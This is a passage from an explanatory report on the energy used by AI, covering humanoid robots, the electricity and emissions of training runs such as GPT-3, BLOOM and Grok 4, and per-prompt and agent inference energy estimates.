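But movement is no longer hard in general. In 2026 a humanoid called Lightning finished the Beijing half-marathon ahead of every human runner, although it fell and its handlers had to pick it up. Handling objects remains difficult. Weave Robotics is about to take orders for an $8,000 robot that folds laundry but can't fold blankets, sheets or inside-out clothes.

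*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports the best recent test. Figure tested robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes they had never been in. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version of the model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

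This suggests that a shortage of data explains much of the paradox. Companies trained language models on text that people had already written, but nobody had kept comparable records of how hands move, so robot makers have to pay people to produce them. Walking was easier because robots could practise it in simulation. A robot's mistakes also have worse consequences. Jedediyah Williams, a robotics researcher whom Prof G Media interviewed, points out that people can rerun software after an error but cannot get a robot to "unbreak your dishes". A chatbot that succeeded 56% of the time could still be useful if its user checked the answers, but a robot that leaves nearly half its chores unfinished, or breaks something while trying, mostly creates work.

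### Can robots learn to use their hands?

Brooks thinks more video will not solve the problem. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual work as well and more cheaply within decades. The companies hope that learning from large amounts of data will work for hands as it did for speech, pictures and text. Brooks replies that in those cases engineers had first worked out how to present the data. For speech recognition, for instance, they used methods from the telephone industry to filter the sound and keep what a listener needs.

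Brooks argues that companies working on robot hands are recording the wrong thing. Video shows how fingers move but not the forces they feel, and skilled handling depends on reacting to those forces. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch alone, according to Fortune (2025). Brooks has built robots for decades and sold thousands of them, so his judgement carries weight, but he also has a commercial interest because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He complains that investors ask him why they have no legs.

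The makers have responded partly by improving the hands. Figure gave the Figure 03 a camera in each palm, softer fingertips and a touch sensor of its own design, after finding that commercially available sensors could not withstand real use. The optional hands for the H2 Plus have more than 1,000 touch-sensing points on each fingertip, or over 5,000 per hand. A human hand has about 17,000 light-touch sensors. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes touch sensing and force control in NEO's hands too, but concludes that the robot still lacks reliable autonomy.

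Better sensors answer only half of Brooks's objection. A robot that can feel still has to learn how to respond to what it feels, and he maintains that nobody is collecting detailed data on how people respond to touch. Figure's 56% does not settle the matter either. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had already argued that robots can fold towels by sight alone, with a simple pinching grip and a precision of only one to three centimetres. He proposes other tests instead, including cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand and hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, with at least one button done up. Passing those tests in homes the robot had not seen would be much stronger evidence against Brooks.

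### What a million robots would draw

Suppose that a million humanoids each worked eight hours a day, every day of the year, at the average power their makers' figures imply, and that charging wasted 15% of the electricity. The working hours and the charging loss are assumptions. The last row of the table is for a data centre that draws 1 GW all year.

| | Power while all are working | Electricity in a year |
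|---|---|---|
| A million NEOs | 0.21 GW | 0.7 TWh |
| A million H2 Pluses | 0.32 GW | 1.1 TWh |
| A million Figure 03s | 0.46 GW | 1.6 TWh |
| One 1 GW data centre | 1 GW | 8.8 TWh |

A million robots would use between 8% and 18% as much electricity as the one site. If Figure's robots worked 20 hours a day, the share would rise to 45%. The comparison does not measure which does more useful work.

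The Figure 03 charges at up to 2 kW, so a million of them plugged in together at the end of a shift could briefly draw 2 GW, twice as much as the data centre. That load would be spread over thousands of factories and homes, where each robot would draw about as much as an electric kettle, and operators could stagger the charging.

The table also leaves out any computing done off the robot. If each robot kept a tenth of a GB300 chip busy while it worked, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, the total would rise by 0.17 GW, almost doubling the figure for NEO. The real share of a chip could be far smaller or larger, depending on how much of the computing the makers move off the robot.

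The purchase price of a humanoid robot is a bigger obstacle than its electricity use. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a Figure 03 on this schedule would use about $130 of electricity a year, compared with the IEA's figure of $100,000 for an industrial humanoid. By contrast, nearly all the cost of Čapek's robots was upkeep. A million robots at $100,000 each would cost $100 billion, at least twice as much as a 1 GW AI data centre. At NEO's price they would cost $20 billion.

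The robots' electricity use would matter more if the most ambitious forecasts came true. Morgan Stanley predicts a billion humanoids by 2050. On the same assumptions, a billion Figure 03s would use about 1,600 TWh a year, more than three times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Prof G Media finds the forecast unbelievable because sales would have to grow by 69% a year for 25 years, while smartphone sales at their peak grew by 30% to 40% a year for nine years. Figure has raised its output from one robot a day to one an hour. Its first production line can make up to 12,000 a year, and at that rate a million would take 83 years.

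## Training one model

A humanoid robot's battery gives its energy use almost directly. A training run may keep a hundred thousand accelerators busy for months, and researchers work out its energy from four numbers:

energy = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × PUE

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the server's ordinary processors, memory, fans and network switches. PUE then accounts for the building's overheads. Developers who publish figures usually give GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. A thousand GPUs running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours.

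### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in 2024. Its model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a model, is reproduced on Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. It lists 30.84 million GPU-hours of training on NVIDIA H100 chips at 700 W each, which multiply to 21.6 GWh.

Meta describes the 700 W as adjusted for the building's overhead, but it is exactly the H100's maximum draw, so the 21.6 GWh seems to leave out both the rest of the server hardware and the building. Using the maximum also overstates the chips' own consumption, because chips in training rarely run at that level. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, multiplies the chip's maximum by 2.03 to cover the other hardware and then by about three-quarters to get the average draw, which turns 700 W into roughly 1,070 W.

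The estimate also depends on PUE. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy used in inference, gives an industry average of about 1.56 and a range of 1.08 to 1.09 for leading sites. Training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 35 GWh at a PUE of 1.08 and about 51 GWh at 1.56. Meta runs its own large data centres, so the lower estimate is more likely, but even that is 60% above the simple sum.

The card also lists emissions of 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide based on the local grid, and zero after accounting for the clean power Meta buys. The first figure equals 0.41 kg per kilowatt-hour if training used 21.6 GWh. At 35 GWh, emissions would be nearer 14,700 tonnes.

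### The five cars

The most widely repeated figure for the emissions from training a model predates today's chatbots, and it is wrong. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum measured the power of GPUs during short training runs of several language models. They multiplied it by the training times reported by the models' developers, added data-centre overhead at a PUE of 1.58, and converted the energy into emissions using the average for American electricity. Most of the totals were small. Training one large Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since, emitted an estimated 192 pounds (87 kg) of carbon dioxide.

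One estimate put the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of variants of a model to find a better design, at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about five times the 126,000 pounds that an average American car causes over its lifetime, including its fuel. News reports shortened this to the claim that training a single AI model emits as much as five cars, but the figure was for the search, which nobody repeats each time they train the model.

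The estimate for the search was also far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by David Patterson and colleagues, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Patterson's co-author David So had led the search at Google, so the team knew what it had run. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the program trained full-size models, when it had trained small ones on a cut-down task. This assumption alone made the estimate nearly 19 times too high. They had also assumed ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, while Google used its own TPUs in an efficient one, which accounts for the remaining factor of nearly five.

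Google had an interest in a lower number, but its researchers had the records of the run, while Strubell's team was working only from the published description. Any estimate made from outside, including the newest ones, can be wrong for the same reason.

### GPT-3 and BLOOM

Patterson and colleagues also produced the standard figure for training GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2020. Their calculation used 10,000 NVIDIA V100 chips running for 14.8 days, an average power of 330 W per chip including its share of the server, and a PUE of 1.1. The formula gives about 1,290 MWh. They published a total of 1,287 MWh and emissions of 552 tonnes.

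BLOOM, an open model that an international group of researchers trained in France in 2022, is almost the same size, with 176 billion parameters. Sasha Luccioni, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat, in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (2022), put its training at 433 MWh. They split the emissions three ways:

| Source of BLOOM's emissions | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Share |
|---|---|---|
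| Running the chips during training | 24.7 | 49% |
| Power the cluster draws even when idle | 14.6 | 29% |
| Manufacturing the equipment | 11.2 | 22% |
| Total | 50.5 | 100% |

The 433 MWh figure for training BLOOM is 1.08 million GPU-hours multiplied by the chip's maximum power of 400 W, so it excludes servers and overhead. The French grid emitted about 57 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, so the 14.6 tonnes of idle emissions imply about another 256 MWh. That brings BLOOM's total to nearly 690 MWh, more than half of GPT-3's 1,287 MWh, rather than the third that people often calculate from the 433 MWh alone.

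The difference in emissions comes mostly from the grid. In Patterson's estimate, generating GPT-3's electricity emitted about 430 grams per kilowatt-hour. The French figure is less than a seventh of that because France gets most of its power from nuclear plants. On such a clean grid, manufacturing the equipment, which most training estimates ignore, accounts for more than a fifth of total emissions.

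### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Estimates like these became harder to make in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and declined to give its size, hardware or training computation, citing competition and safety. Most other leading developers now withhold the same facts. The French company Mistral is a partial exception. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes its combined figures for training Mistral Large 2 and 18 months of use, which are 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water.

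The most detailed public estimate for a recent model is Epoch AI's for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It starts from 246 million H100-hours.

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at their maximum power | 246 million hours × 0.7 kW | 172 GWh |
| Other hardware in and around the servers | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and other building overhead (PUE) | × 1.2 | 420 GWh |
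| Average draw as a share of the maximum | × about 0.75 | 315 GWh |

Epoch AI's published figure is 310 GWh, about 240 times GPT-3's. By these factors the chips themselves account for only 41% of the electricity.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, compares this 310 GWh with the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That comparison includes petrol, heating fuel and industry, and assumes about 81 MWh per person. At the 8.76 MWh of electricity per household per year implied by the IEA's household comparison, 310 GWh would supply about 35,000 households. Both comparisons are correct, but they give very different impressions.

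The power a training run needs, which matters to the local grid, depends on how long the run takes as well as on its total energy use. If the 246 million chip-hours took 100 days, xAI needed about 102,000 chips drawing 130 MW. If they took 50 days, it needed twice as many chips and 260 MW, for the same energy.

Epoch AI estimates the cost at $490 million, mainly by multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour. At its assumed 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the total. Epoch AI also estimates that training used about 750 million litres of water and, based on the emissions of gas-fired power, released 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

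The number of chip-hours is the least certain part of this estimate. Epoch AI worked it out from what xAI had said about an earlier model, Grok 3, and about how much it had scaled up since, statements that Epoch AI calls vague. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would mean that each chip averaged 57% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for this stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. If xAI's chips had averaged only 35%, the same arithmetic would have taken 400 million chip-hours and about 510 GWh. The H100 should do better than that, so 310 GWh is a reasonable central figure, but a true figure 50% higher would not be surprising.

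Less is known about training runs in 2026. In September Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, 14 months after its release. Developers have very probably trained larger models since, without disclosing enough for anyone to measure them. The computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (plausibly four- to sixfold). A run five times the size of Grok 4's, on chips 40% more efficient, would use about 1.1 TWh. Informal guesses for the largest models of early 2026 are lower than that in computation, at around 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size might draw 300 MW for three months, using about 650 GWh. Both energy figures are less certain than the Grok 4 estimate.

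### Where the power of a run is heading

The largest individual runs already draw more than 100 MW, according to Epoch AI, and the power they need has grown 2.2-fold a year. Computation has grown much faster, by about 4.5-fold a year. Power has grown more slowly because the leading chips do about 40% more arithmetic per unit of energy each year, and because runs have become 26% to 50% longer each year, which spreads the work over more days. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 for the more efficient chips and by 1.38 for the longer runs gives 2.3, close to the measured rate.

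The second reason will fade, because many runs already last more than 100 days and developers do not want to wait much longer for a new model. If runs lengthen by only 15% a year, the same division gives 2.8. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, and Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest runs will need between 4 and 16 GW by 2030. A 100-day run at that power would use 10 to 38 TWh. The forecast extends existing trends without examining in detail whether the power supply can be built, and Epoch AI doubts that the upper end is feasible.

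Training energy grows faster than power, because spreading the same computation over a longer run reduces the power needed but not the energy. Computation grows 4.5 times a year and efficiency 1.4 times, so energy grows about 3.2 times a year.

The largest power station in the United States can generate about 7 GW, so no single plant there could supply a 10 GW training run. Developers could split the run between sites joined by optical fibre, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses.

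### Experiments and failed runs

These figures are all for the final run, which produces the released model. Before that, developers test designs at smaller scale, generate artificial training text, abandon ideas that do not work, and train whole models they never release.

Strubell and colleagues found that training one of their own language-processing models once caused 39 pounds of emissions, but the total with all the tuning and experiments behind it was 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much. The ratio is so high because the model was small, and repeating a small run takes little energy. For BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues found that the final run used 37% of the energy the project used for training and testing models.

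Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went on the final training runs of released models. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only guess at between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%.

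If xAI's final run had been 9.6% of its research computing, the whole effort behind Grok 4 would have used about 3.2 TWh, or 1.4 TWh at MiniMax's share. These estimates are rough because the shares are averages over a year's work on many models. The shares are also based on spending, which overstates the energy used by experiments, since chips spend more time idle between small jobs and draw less power while idle.

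Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's summary of a report by The Information. That is more than eight times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. Anthropic's spending on all computing, including answering customers, had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Larger runs and cheaper results

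Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the arithmetic in a leading training run grew about 1,600-fold and the energy about 240-fold. Energy grew more slowly because hardware became more efficient. A unit of electricity powered between six and seven times as much arithmetic in 2025 as in 2020, an improvement of about 46% a year.

Software has also improved, so reaching a given level of performance takes less computation. Epoch AI's review of the evidence finds that the computation required falls severalfold each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more, though some estimates could change by nearly a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions.

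Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this on a small scale. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. Together that is a factor of about 44 over six years, or a little under twofold a year. This is well below Epoch AI's range, but the experiment probably understates the gains at full scale. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design went into making very large runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured with small models. However, better text may matter less for large models, in which case the experiment would overstate the gains from it.

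The savings do not reduce the energy used to train the leading models, because developers use them to make more capable models. If the computation needed for a given performance falls to a third each year while the computation developers buy grows fivefold, the best new model is trained with the equivalent of 15 times as much computation as last year's. Its training uses about three times as much energy. A company that only wanted to match last year's best model could do so with a third of the computation. Ostrovsky judges that, for the industry as a whole, growth in model size has outweighed the savings.

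### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how well its models predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use this measure to agree on common safety limits. The measure covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. Developers then train the model further by trial and error on tasks, a stage called reinforcement learning.

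The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. To calculate it, the developer takes a piece of text the model has not seen, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

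OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 onwards, on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. This means the probability a typical new model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year until February 2026 and has risen by about 17% a year since.

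The effect on energy use depends on what caused the fall, and OpenAI did not publish the computation used to train each model. If the cause was larger training runs, the energy OpenAI used for training must have jumped in 2026, but if it was better methods, OpenAI may have got far more from a similar amount of electricity.

In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power at once. The data fit this fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. On this account, the fall in loss came from both research and added computing power, and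 so partly from using more electricity.

The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI used a small sample of text and changed how its models cut text into tokens partway through the series, which can alter the score. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage at all, so it can't track the energy developers spend on that stage either.

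### Training a model and raising a person

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defended the energy used to train AI models by comparing it with what it takes to raise a human. He was answering a question in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. Tom's Hardware reports his argument that people, too, become intelligent only after about two decades of living and eating.

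A daily diet of 2,000 kilocalories provides 2.3 kWh, or about 17 MWh over 20 years. The 1,287 MWh used to train GPT-3 is about the food energy that 75 people would consume by the age of 20. The last column of the table replaces food with all the energy an average American uses in 20 years, about 1,620 MWh.

| Training run | Energy | Upbringings, counting food | Upbringings, counting all energy used by an American |
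|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 GWh | 75 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with overhead | 35 GWh | 2,100 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 310 GWh | 18,000 | 190 |

The answer differs about a hundredfold between the two columns. Food alone understates the human total because it leaves out homes, schools and the fuel used to grow, transport and cook the food, which in rich countries is several times the energy in the food itself. The American average overstates it because it includes factories, offices and adults' cars. Altman would also count the evolution that produced the human brain, which no one can sensibly measure in kilowatt-hours. On the other hand, the brain uses only about a fifth of the energy in the food.

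The figures for the machine are also incomplete. They leave out the experiments, the manufacture of the chips, the electricity used to answer users after release, and the food eaten by the millions of people who wrote the training text. They count electricity as it arrives at the data centre, although a gas-fired power station burns roughly two units of energy in fuel to supply one unit of electricity.

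A more basic objection is that training a model doesn't replace raising a child. Children still need food, so the electricity used in training adds to the world's energy use. The comparison would be relevant to sustainability only if models replaced people who were then never born, which nobody proposes. Altman's narrower point is reasonable: it is unfair to compare all the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Would Like To Remind You That Humans Use a Lot* (2026) reports that he also accepted that worry about AI's total energy consumption is fair.

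The strongest argument in the machine's favour is Moravec's point that one machine can copy what another has learned. If 100 million people used Grok 4, its final training run would have taken 3.1 kWh per person, about the energy in a day and a third of food. But developers train new models to replace their leading ones within a year or so, whereas a person raised for 20 years can work for another 40.

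## From one chat answer to an agent's task

A short chat answer uses about a third of a watt-hour. Divided among 100 million users, the electricity used to train Grok 4 comes to 3.1 kWh each, as much as about 9,000 such answers. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and calling itself repeatedly, and it can use that much far sooner. Several estimates from programmers' own logs put a day of heavy agent use at 1 to 5 kWh.

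### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Each new token usually takes another pass through the model, so energy use rises with the length of the answer. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that writing the answer (decode) takes far more time and energy than reading the prompt (prefill).

Moving numbers out of memory can take far more energy than doing arithmetic on them. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy an answer uses from two properties of NVIDIA's H100 chip. One FLOP takes 0.52 trillionths of a joule, and moving one bit from memory takes 11.68 trillionths. A joule is one watt for one second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

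For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, fetching all the parameters for one pass takes about 13 joules, while the arithmetic for one token, at two FLOP per parameter, takes about 0.07 joules. If one user had the chips to herself, every token would require a full fetch, and a 500-token answer would use about 1.8 Wh. If 64 people shared each pass, the same answer would use about 0.04 Wh.

The actual savings from this sharing, called batching, are smaller, partly because the chips still have to read each user's cache separately. Chung and colleagues ran 46 models on H100 chips and the newer B200, and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. They also found that adding chips can save energy. In one test of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, one chip had room for 64 simultaneous answers, while two had room for 2,048 and used less energy per token.

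Long answers use a lot of energy partly because of their length, but results for one model, Qwen 3 32B, show a second reason. The model can answer directly or with reasoning on, in which case it writes out its working before answering.

| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 chip | Chat, reasoning off | Hard problems, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 answers | 128 answers |
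| Energy per token | 0.151 joules | 0.312 joules |
| Energy per answer | 95 joules (0.03 Wh) | 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh) |

The reasoning outputs were 11 times as long but used 23 times as much energy. Each one's cache takes up more of the chip's memory, so the chip can process fewer answers at once and the energy used in each pass is divided among fewer users.

These figures cover the GPU alone. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also logs the power used by a server's ordinary processors and memory, and matches each reading to prefill or decode. The paper reports that GPUs typically account for over 60% of a server's energy. Longer prompts increase the share of energy used in prefill, and larger batches increase the share used in decode.

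### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

Outside researchers can measure open models on their own machines, but only a provider can measure its own service. Google did so for its Gemini app. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, less than a television uses in nine seconds.

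1. They listed every model that serves the app, including those that rank, classify or route prompts, and identified the machines that run each one.
2. They recorded the power drawn at those machines' power supplies and the time each machine spent idle.
3. They multiplied power by time and by the PUE of the data-centre campus.
4. They divided each model's total by the number of prompts it had answered, over a day or longer.
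5. They ranked the models by energy per prompt and found the one that served the middle prompt. That model's average is the published median.

The result splits into four parts:

| Part of the system | Energy per prompt | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| The servers' ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
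| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 100% |

Elsworth and colleagues then repeated the calculation as many benchmarks do, counting only the working accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. This gave 0.10 Wh, less than half the full figure for the same service in the same month.

Published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks rarely include idle machines. Abderaouf Bahi, a computer scientist in Algeria, has collected 134 of these estimates and recorded which equipment each one covers. Google's is the only one that counts idle capacity in full (Bahi 2026, *TokWatt*).

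### The 33-fold fall

The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. The 33-fold drop implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024.

Google's models may not each have become 33 times as efficient. The published median is the average for a single model, the one that serves the middle prompt, so it can drop suddenly when Google moves most users to a smaller model. Elsworth and colleagues list smaller models among the causes, such as Gemini Flash, which Google trains with a larger model as teacher. Users still benefit if the small model answers as well as the old large one did. But someone who chose Google's largest model in both years may have seen a much smaller fall, and the paper gives no figure for that model.

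### What 0.24 Wh leaves out

Google's total electricity use for Gemini depends on the mean energy per prompt, which the paper does not give. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts, with very long texts or on little-used models, take far more energy than the rest and would pull the mean away from a typical prompt. The median is a sensible way to tell a user about an ordinary question, but total electricity use includes the outliers.

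Suppose nine prompts in ten use 0.24 Wh and the tenth is a reasoning task that uses 4.7 Wh, the central value in Bahi's database. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.69 Wh, nearly three times as high. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues similarly calculate in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that total energy can more than double if 10% of daily requests need long reasoning.

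The measurement covers text prompts only. Bahi's central value for generating one image is 1.2 Wh, and the videos that Chung and colleagues generated each used between 7 and 320 Wh, counting only the GPU.

Google also left out training, the internet outside its data centres, and the user's phone or laptop. Including training could more than double Google's figure. OpenAI reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in mid-2025, according to the IEA. If a model answered that many prompts a day for a year and took as much energy to train as Grok 4, training would add about 0.34 Wh to each prompt. A model that answered fewer prompts would use more training energy per prompt.

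Nobody outside Google can check the readings, and Google has an interest in reporting a low number. Its figure for carbon per prompt also depends on how it counts the clean power it buys.

Despite these objections, 0.24 Wh is still a sound figure for the energy of an ordinary text question to Gemini in 2025. It was measured on machines in normal use, it includes equipment that most estimates omit, and it agrees with other people's estimates made by different methods. It cannot be used as the average for all requests, so multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Google's total.

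### From 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh

For about two years, most public discussion used a figure ten times higher. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request used about 3 Wh. He based this on the specifications of NVIDIA's older A100 chips, an assumed model size of 175 billion parameters and a guess at the length of a typical exchange. Google had said in 2009 that a web search took 0.3 Wh, so a chat answer seemed to use as much electricity as ten searches.

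Epoch AI repeated the estimate in early 2025 for the newer GPT-4o running on H100 chips. Assuming a mixture of experts with about 100 billion active parameters, it estimated 0.3 Wh per query. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. He gave no method and did not say which equipment the figure covered, so it is weak evidence by itself. Oviedo and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, modelled large services under realistic conditions and found a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with half of all queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They conclude that several prominent estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because those estimates assumed conditions unlike those of a busy service.

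Energy estimates depend heavily on assumptions. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer in Bahi's database span a hundredfold range, from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, even after Bahi adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The five that describe the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large service, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because two come from the companies themselves and the other three are models that rely on guesses about the same secret systems.

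Tests on open models are the best outside check on the companies' figures. Across all the models Chung and colleagues tested, a chat answer of about 700 tokens took an average of 184 joules, or 0.05 Wh, on a B200. Multiplying by 1.72, Google's ratio of total energy to accelerator energy, gives about 0.09 Wh. This is lower than the companies' figures, as expected, because the tests used the most efficient settings for each model. A fixed ratio also does not correct for how busy the machines are. Multiplying Google's own narrow figure of 0.10 Wh by the same ratio gives only 0.17 Wh, well short of its full figure of 0.24 Wh, because the narrow figure came from the most efficient sites.

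Chips use much more energy per prompt when they serve one person at a time. When Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM for 18 days without batching, it used about 4 Wh per prompt. Two benchmarks of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, produced figures of about 0.3 and 1.7 Wh because they were based on different assumptions about how the model would run.

The 3 Wh estimate may have been reasonable for its time, since Google's median was still about 8 Wh a year later. It is about ten times too high for a short answer today, but "an AI query" now covers much more than that.

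### The IEA's ladder of tasks

A chart in the IEA's April 2026 report shows how energy use rises with the kind of work, on a scale where each step is ten times the last. The table lists the chart's values from lowest to highest.

| Task | GPU energy |
|---|---|
| Text answer, 70-billion-parameter model, reasoning off | 0.05 Wh |
| Text answer, large mixture-of-experts model | 0.31 Wh |
| Agent, reasoning off | 1.14 Wh |
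| Text answer, the same 70-billion-parameter model, reasoning on | 7.6 Wh |
| Agent, reasoning on | 50 Wh |

The 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The larger one is the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion parameters for each token. The IEA took the three values for text answers from AI Energy Score, a public benchmark of open models. It estimated the agents' energy use rather than measuring it. It assumed a moderate task of four to six consecutive calls to the 70-billion-parameter model and scaled the energy up by the number of tokens.

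All five values count only the GPUs' electricity, leaving out ordinary processors, cooling and other equipment. Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist who writes about energy, points out that GPUs may use only 50% to 60% of a large site's electricity, so the whole-site figures could be nearly twice as high (Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*). The agent with reasoning would then use about 100 Wh. The IEA treats its agent values as order-of-magnitude estimates only.

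The 150-fold gap between 0.05 and 7.6 Wh probably overstates how much energy reasoning usually adds. AI Energy Score runs one prompt at a time, so the energy used to fetch the parameters isn't shared among several users' tokens. At 13 joules a token, 0.05 Wh is enough for only about 14 tokens, roughly one short sentence, while 7.6 Wh is enough for about 2,000. The comparison seems to be between a very brief reply and a full page of working.

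Other comparisons give smaller ratios. In AI Energy Score's tests of 40 open models, reasoning took 30 times as much energy on average, as Fortune (2025) reported in December. Chung and colleagues found that it took 25 times as much across their models. Bahi's central values differ by a factor of 14, though nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value come from one modelling study. A ratio of 15 to 30 is therefore a better guide than 150, and it applies only to questions on which the model reasons at length.

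### Why agents reread so much

A programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent opens files, changes some code, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. At each step, the software on the programmer's computer sends the whole conversation back to the model, including every file and error message so far. With the provider's cache, the accelerators don't have to process the earlier text again, but they still have to read the cache for each new token they generate.

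Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The logs cover 42 sessions, 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens. Cached text that the model read again made up 94.8% of the tokens, and the model's output made up 0.4%. The model read about 260 cached tokens for each token it wrote.

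The conversation also grows during a session. The model read an average of 70,000 cached tokens per step in the first tenth of a long session and 372,000 in the last tenth, although it wrote about the same amount per step in both. Even when the engineer only asked for an explanation, the median request used 182,000 tokens, because the model read the earlier conversation along with the new question.

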